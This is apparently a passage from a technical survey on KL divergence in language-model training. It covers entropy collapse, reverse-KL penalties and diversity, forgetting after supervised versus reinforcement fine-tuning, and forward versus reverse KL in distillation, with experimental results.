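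The same paper identifies a cause of collapse that does not depend on the direction of KL. Suppose a policy gives two correct answers equal probability, and a noisy update moves it to 60–40 or 40–60 with equal chance. The average probabilities stay the same, but entropy falls from 0.693 to 0.673 in both cases. Such losses accumulate, as in repeated rejection sampling fine-tuning. The researchers prove that expected entropy falls when every answer earns the same reward, provided entropy is a concave function of the parameters along each possible update. In their experiments, entropy tended to fall over a long run even when every answer earned a reward of −1. Baselines slowed the loss of entropy in ordinary reinforcement learning.

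### When a reverse-KL penalty preserves diversity

*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen et al., 2025) proves a similar result for planning, modeled as finding a path through a network of nodes. Once a policy trained without a KL penalty has learned to take only valid steps, the expected KL divergence from the uniform distribution over those steps to the policy's distribution never falls from one update to the next. Diversity can therefore keep shrinking after the policy reaches perfect accuracy.

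In experiments with a one-layer transformer and a graph of 100 nodes, the unpenalized policy reached 100% accuracy on the training pairs and eventually produced only one path for each pair. Its accuracy on new pairs fell as its diversity disappeared.

With a reverse-KL penalty of strength λ, training can come to rest only where each possible next node k has probability zero or a probability proportional to

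a(k) exp(v(k)/λ)

where v(k) is the probability that a path through k turns out to be valid. This is a reward-tilted distribution for a single step, so equally good next nodes keep their base-model proportions, provided that none has dropped to zero.

The result depends on the base model. If the only valid step has a base probability of 0.1% and λ is 0.2, the penalty limits its probability to about 13%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the penalty preserves diversity when the base model is reasonably capable. In their experiments, a stronger penalty gave more varied paths but lower training accuracy. Their theorem does not guarantee diversity, because it also allows a policy to stop changing after losing some valid steps entirely. This is consistent with Dymetman's three-token experiment, where the best policy for the objective was more varied than the one that training found.

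### Forgetting after fine-tuning

Two studies from 2025 found that supervised fine-tuning causes more forgetting than reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning minimizes a forward KL from the training data to the policy, so these results suggest that covering the target distribution does not also protect the model's other abilities.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. They compared supervised fine-tuning with GRPO, using a binary reward and no KL penalty for GRPO. They measured the language model's forgetting with six tests of knowledge, common sense, instruction following and programming, all unrelated to the training tasks. They ran dozens of settings for each method and compared the best trade-offs between learning and forgetting.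 With GRPO, scores on the old tasks hardly changed as the model learned the new one. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar scores on the new task only by losing much of the model's performance on the old ones, most clearly when the new task was mathematics.

The best predictor of forgetting was KL(a || π), the forward KL from the base model to the trained policy, measured on the new task. In a small image-recognition experiment, this divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, and supervised and reinforcement learning followed the same curve. For the language models, it explained 71%.

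The image experiment also separates the target from the training method. The task was to classify handwritten digits as even or odd, and any digit of the correct parity counted as correct, so "8" was an acceptable answer for an image of a 4. Ordinary supervised training used an arbitrary choice among the acceptable labels. Shenfeld and colleagues also calculated the label distribution closest in KL to the original network's, among those that give probability only to acceptable digits. By the theorem for pointwise constraints, this is the filtered distribution. For an image of a 4, if the network gave probabilities of 0.5 to "4", 0.2 to "8" and 0.3 to odd digits, the new labels would be "4" 71% of the time and "8" 29% of the time.

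Supervised training on these labels, which is forward-KL training toward exactly the target recommended in distribution matching, caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. Supervised training on answers from the network that reinforcement learning had produced caused about as much forgetting as reinforcement learning itself. The direction of KL therefore cannot explain why ordinary supervised fine-tuning caused so much forgetting, and the explanation is that its target was farther from the original model.

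Reinforcement learning keeps a model close to its original state because the model learns from its own answers. At the start, this can only raise the probability of answers the model already writes, while supervised training may use solutions from people or other outside sources that the model would almost never produce. Shenfeld and colleagues also considered whether negative examples were the cause, since GRPO makes wrong answers less likely and supervised training does not. A model trained with a version of REINFORCE that used only correct answers also stayed close to the base model, which favors learning from the model's own answers as the explanation.

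*Retaining by Doing* (2025) reaches the same conclusion. REINFORCE was as resistant to forgetting as GRPO, so GRPO's way of normalizing rewards did not cause the resistance. Supervised training on answers generated only once, by the initial model, led to severe forgetting. Generating new answers at the start of each pass through the data greatly reduced forgetting. Supervised training on answers collected during a reinforcement learning run also reduced it.

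The severe forgetting from training on the initial model's own answers seems to conflict with the digit experiment, where training on the filtered distribution worked best. The difference is probably that the digit experiment used the exact target probabilities, while a fixed set of texts contains only a few answers per prompt. Repeated training on those answers fits the sample rather than the distribution behind it and makes other good answers less likely. Fresh samples reduce this overfitting. If this explanation is right, rejection sampling fine-tuning needs many different answers to benefit from its target distribution.

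The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains the results of *Retaining by Doing* by associating supervised fine-tuning with forward KL and reinforcement learning with reverse KL. It says the key difference is which distribution supplies the samples. This pairing of KL direction and sample source is common but not necessary, since distributional policy gradients minimize a forward KL on samples from the policy. Including them in a test of forgetting would separate the effect of KL direction from that of sample source.

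### Forward and reverse KL with the same teacher

Distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher, allows a comparison with a fixed target that is easy to sample from. The developer can minimize KL(teacher || student) by supervised training on the teacher's answers, or KL(student || teacher) by sampling from the student and comparing the two models' probabilities. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* reports both. The scores are average accuracies on three mathematics tests, with 16 answers per problem:

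| Student | Teacher | Before training | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | itself after 50 steps of GRPO | 8.1% | 16.8% | 17.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | itself after 100 steps | 8.1% | 19.8% | 20.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | itself after 200 steps | 8.1% | 26.1% | 26.6% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | JustRL | 53.6% | 72.9% | 72.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | JustRL | 15.3% | 47.5% | 3.2% |

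When the teacher was close to the student, reverse KL did slightly better than forward KL. With a much stronger teacher, the two were nearly equal for one student. The other student lost most of its ability under reverse KL, while forward KL tripled its score.

The researchers attribute the pattern to gradient noise. Reverse KL weights each sampled answer by the log ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's. If the two models are identical, every weight is zero and the student does not change, while forward-KL updates still move it at random. But when the student often generates answers to which the teacher assigns extremely low probability, the log ratios become large and the reverse-KL gradient can become much noisier. The forward-KL gradient does not contain these ratios because its samples come directly from the teacher.

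That advantage depends on having such samples instead of importance weights. The results also come from one random seed. They measure accuracy, so they do not show which student kept more of the teacher's variety.
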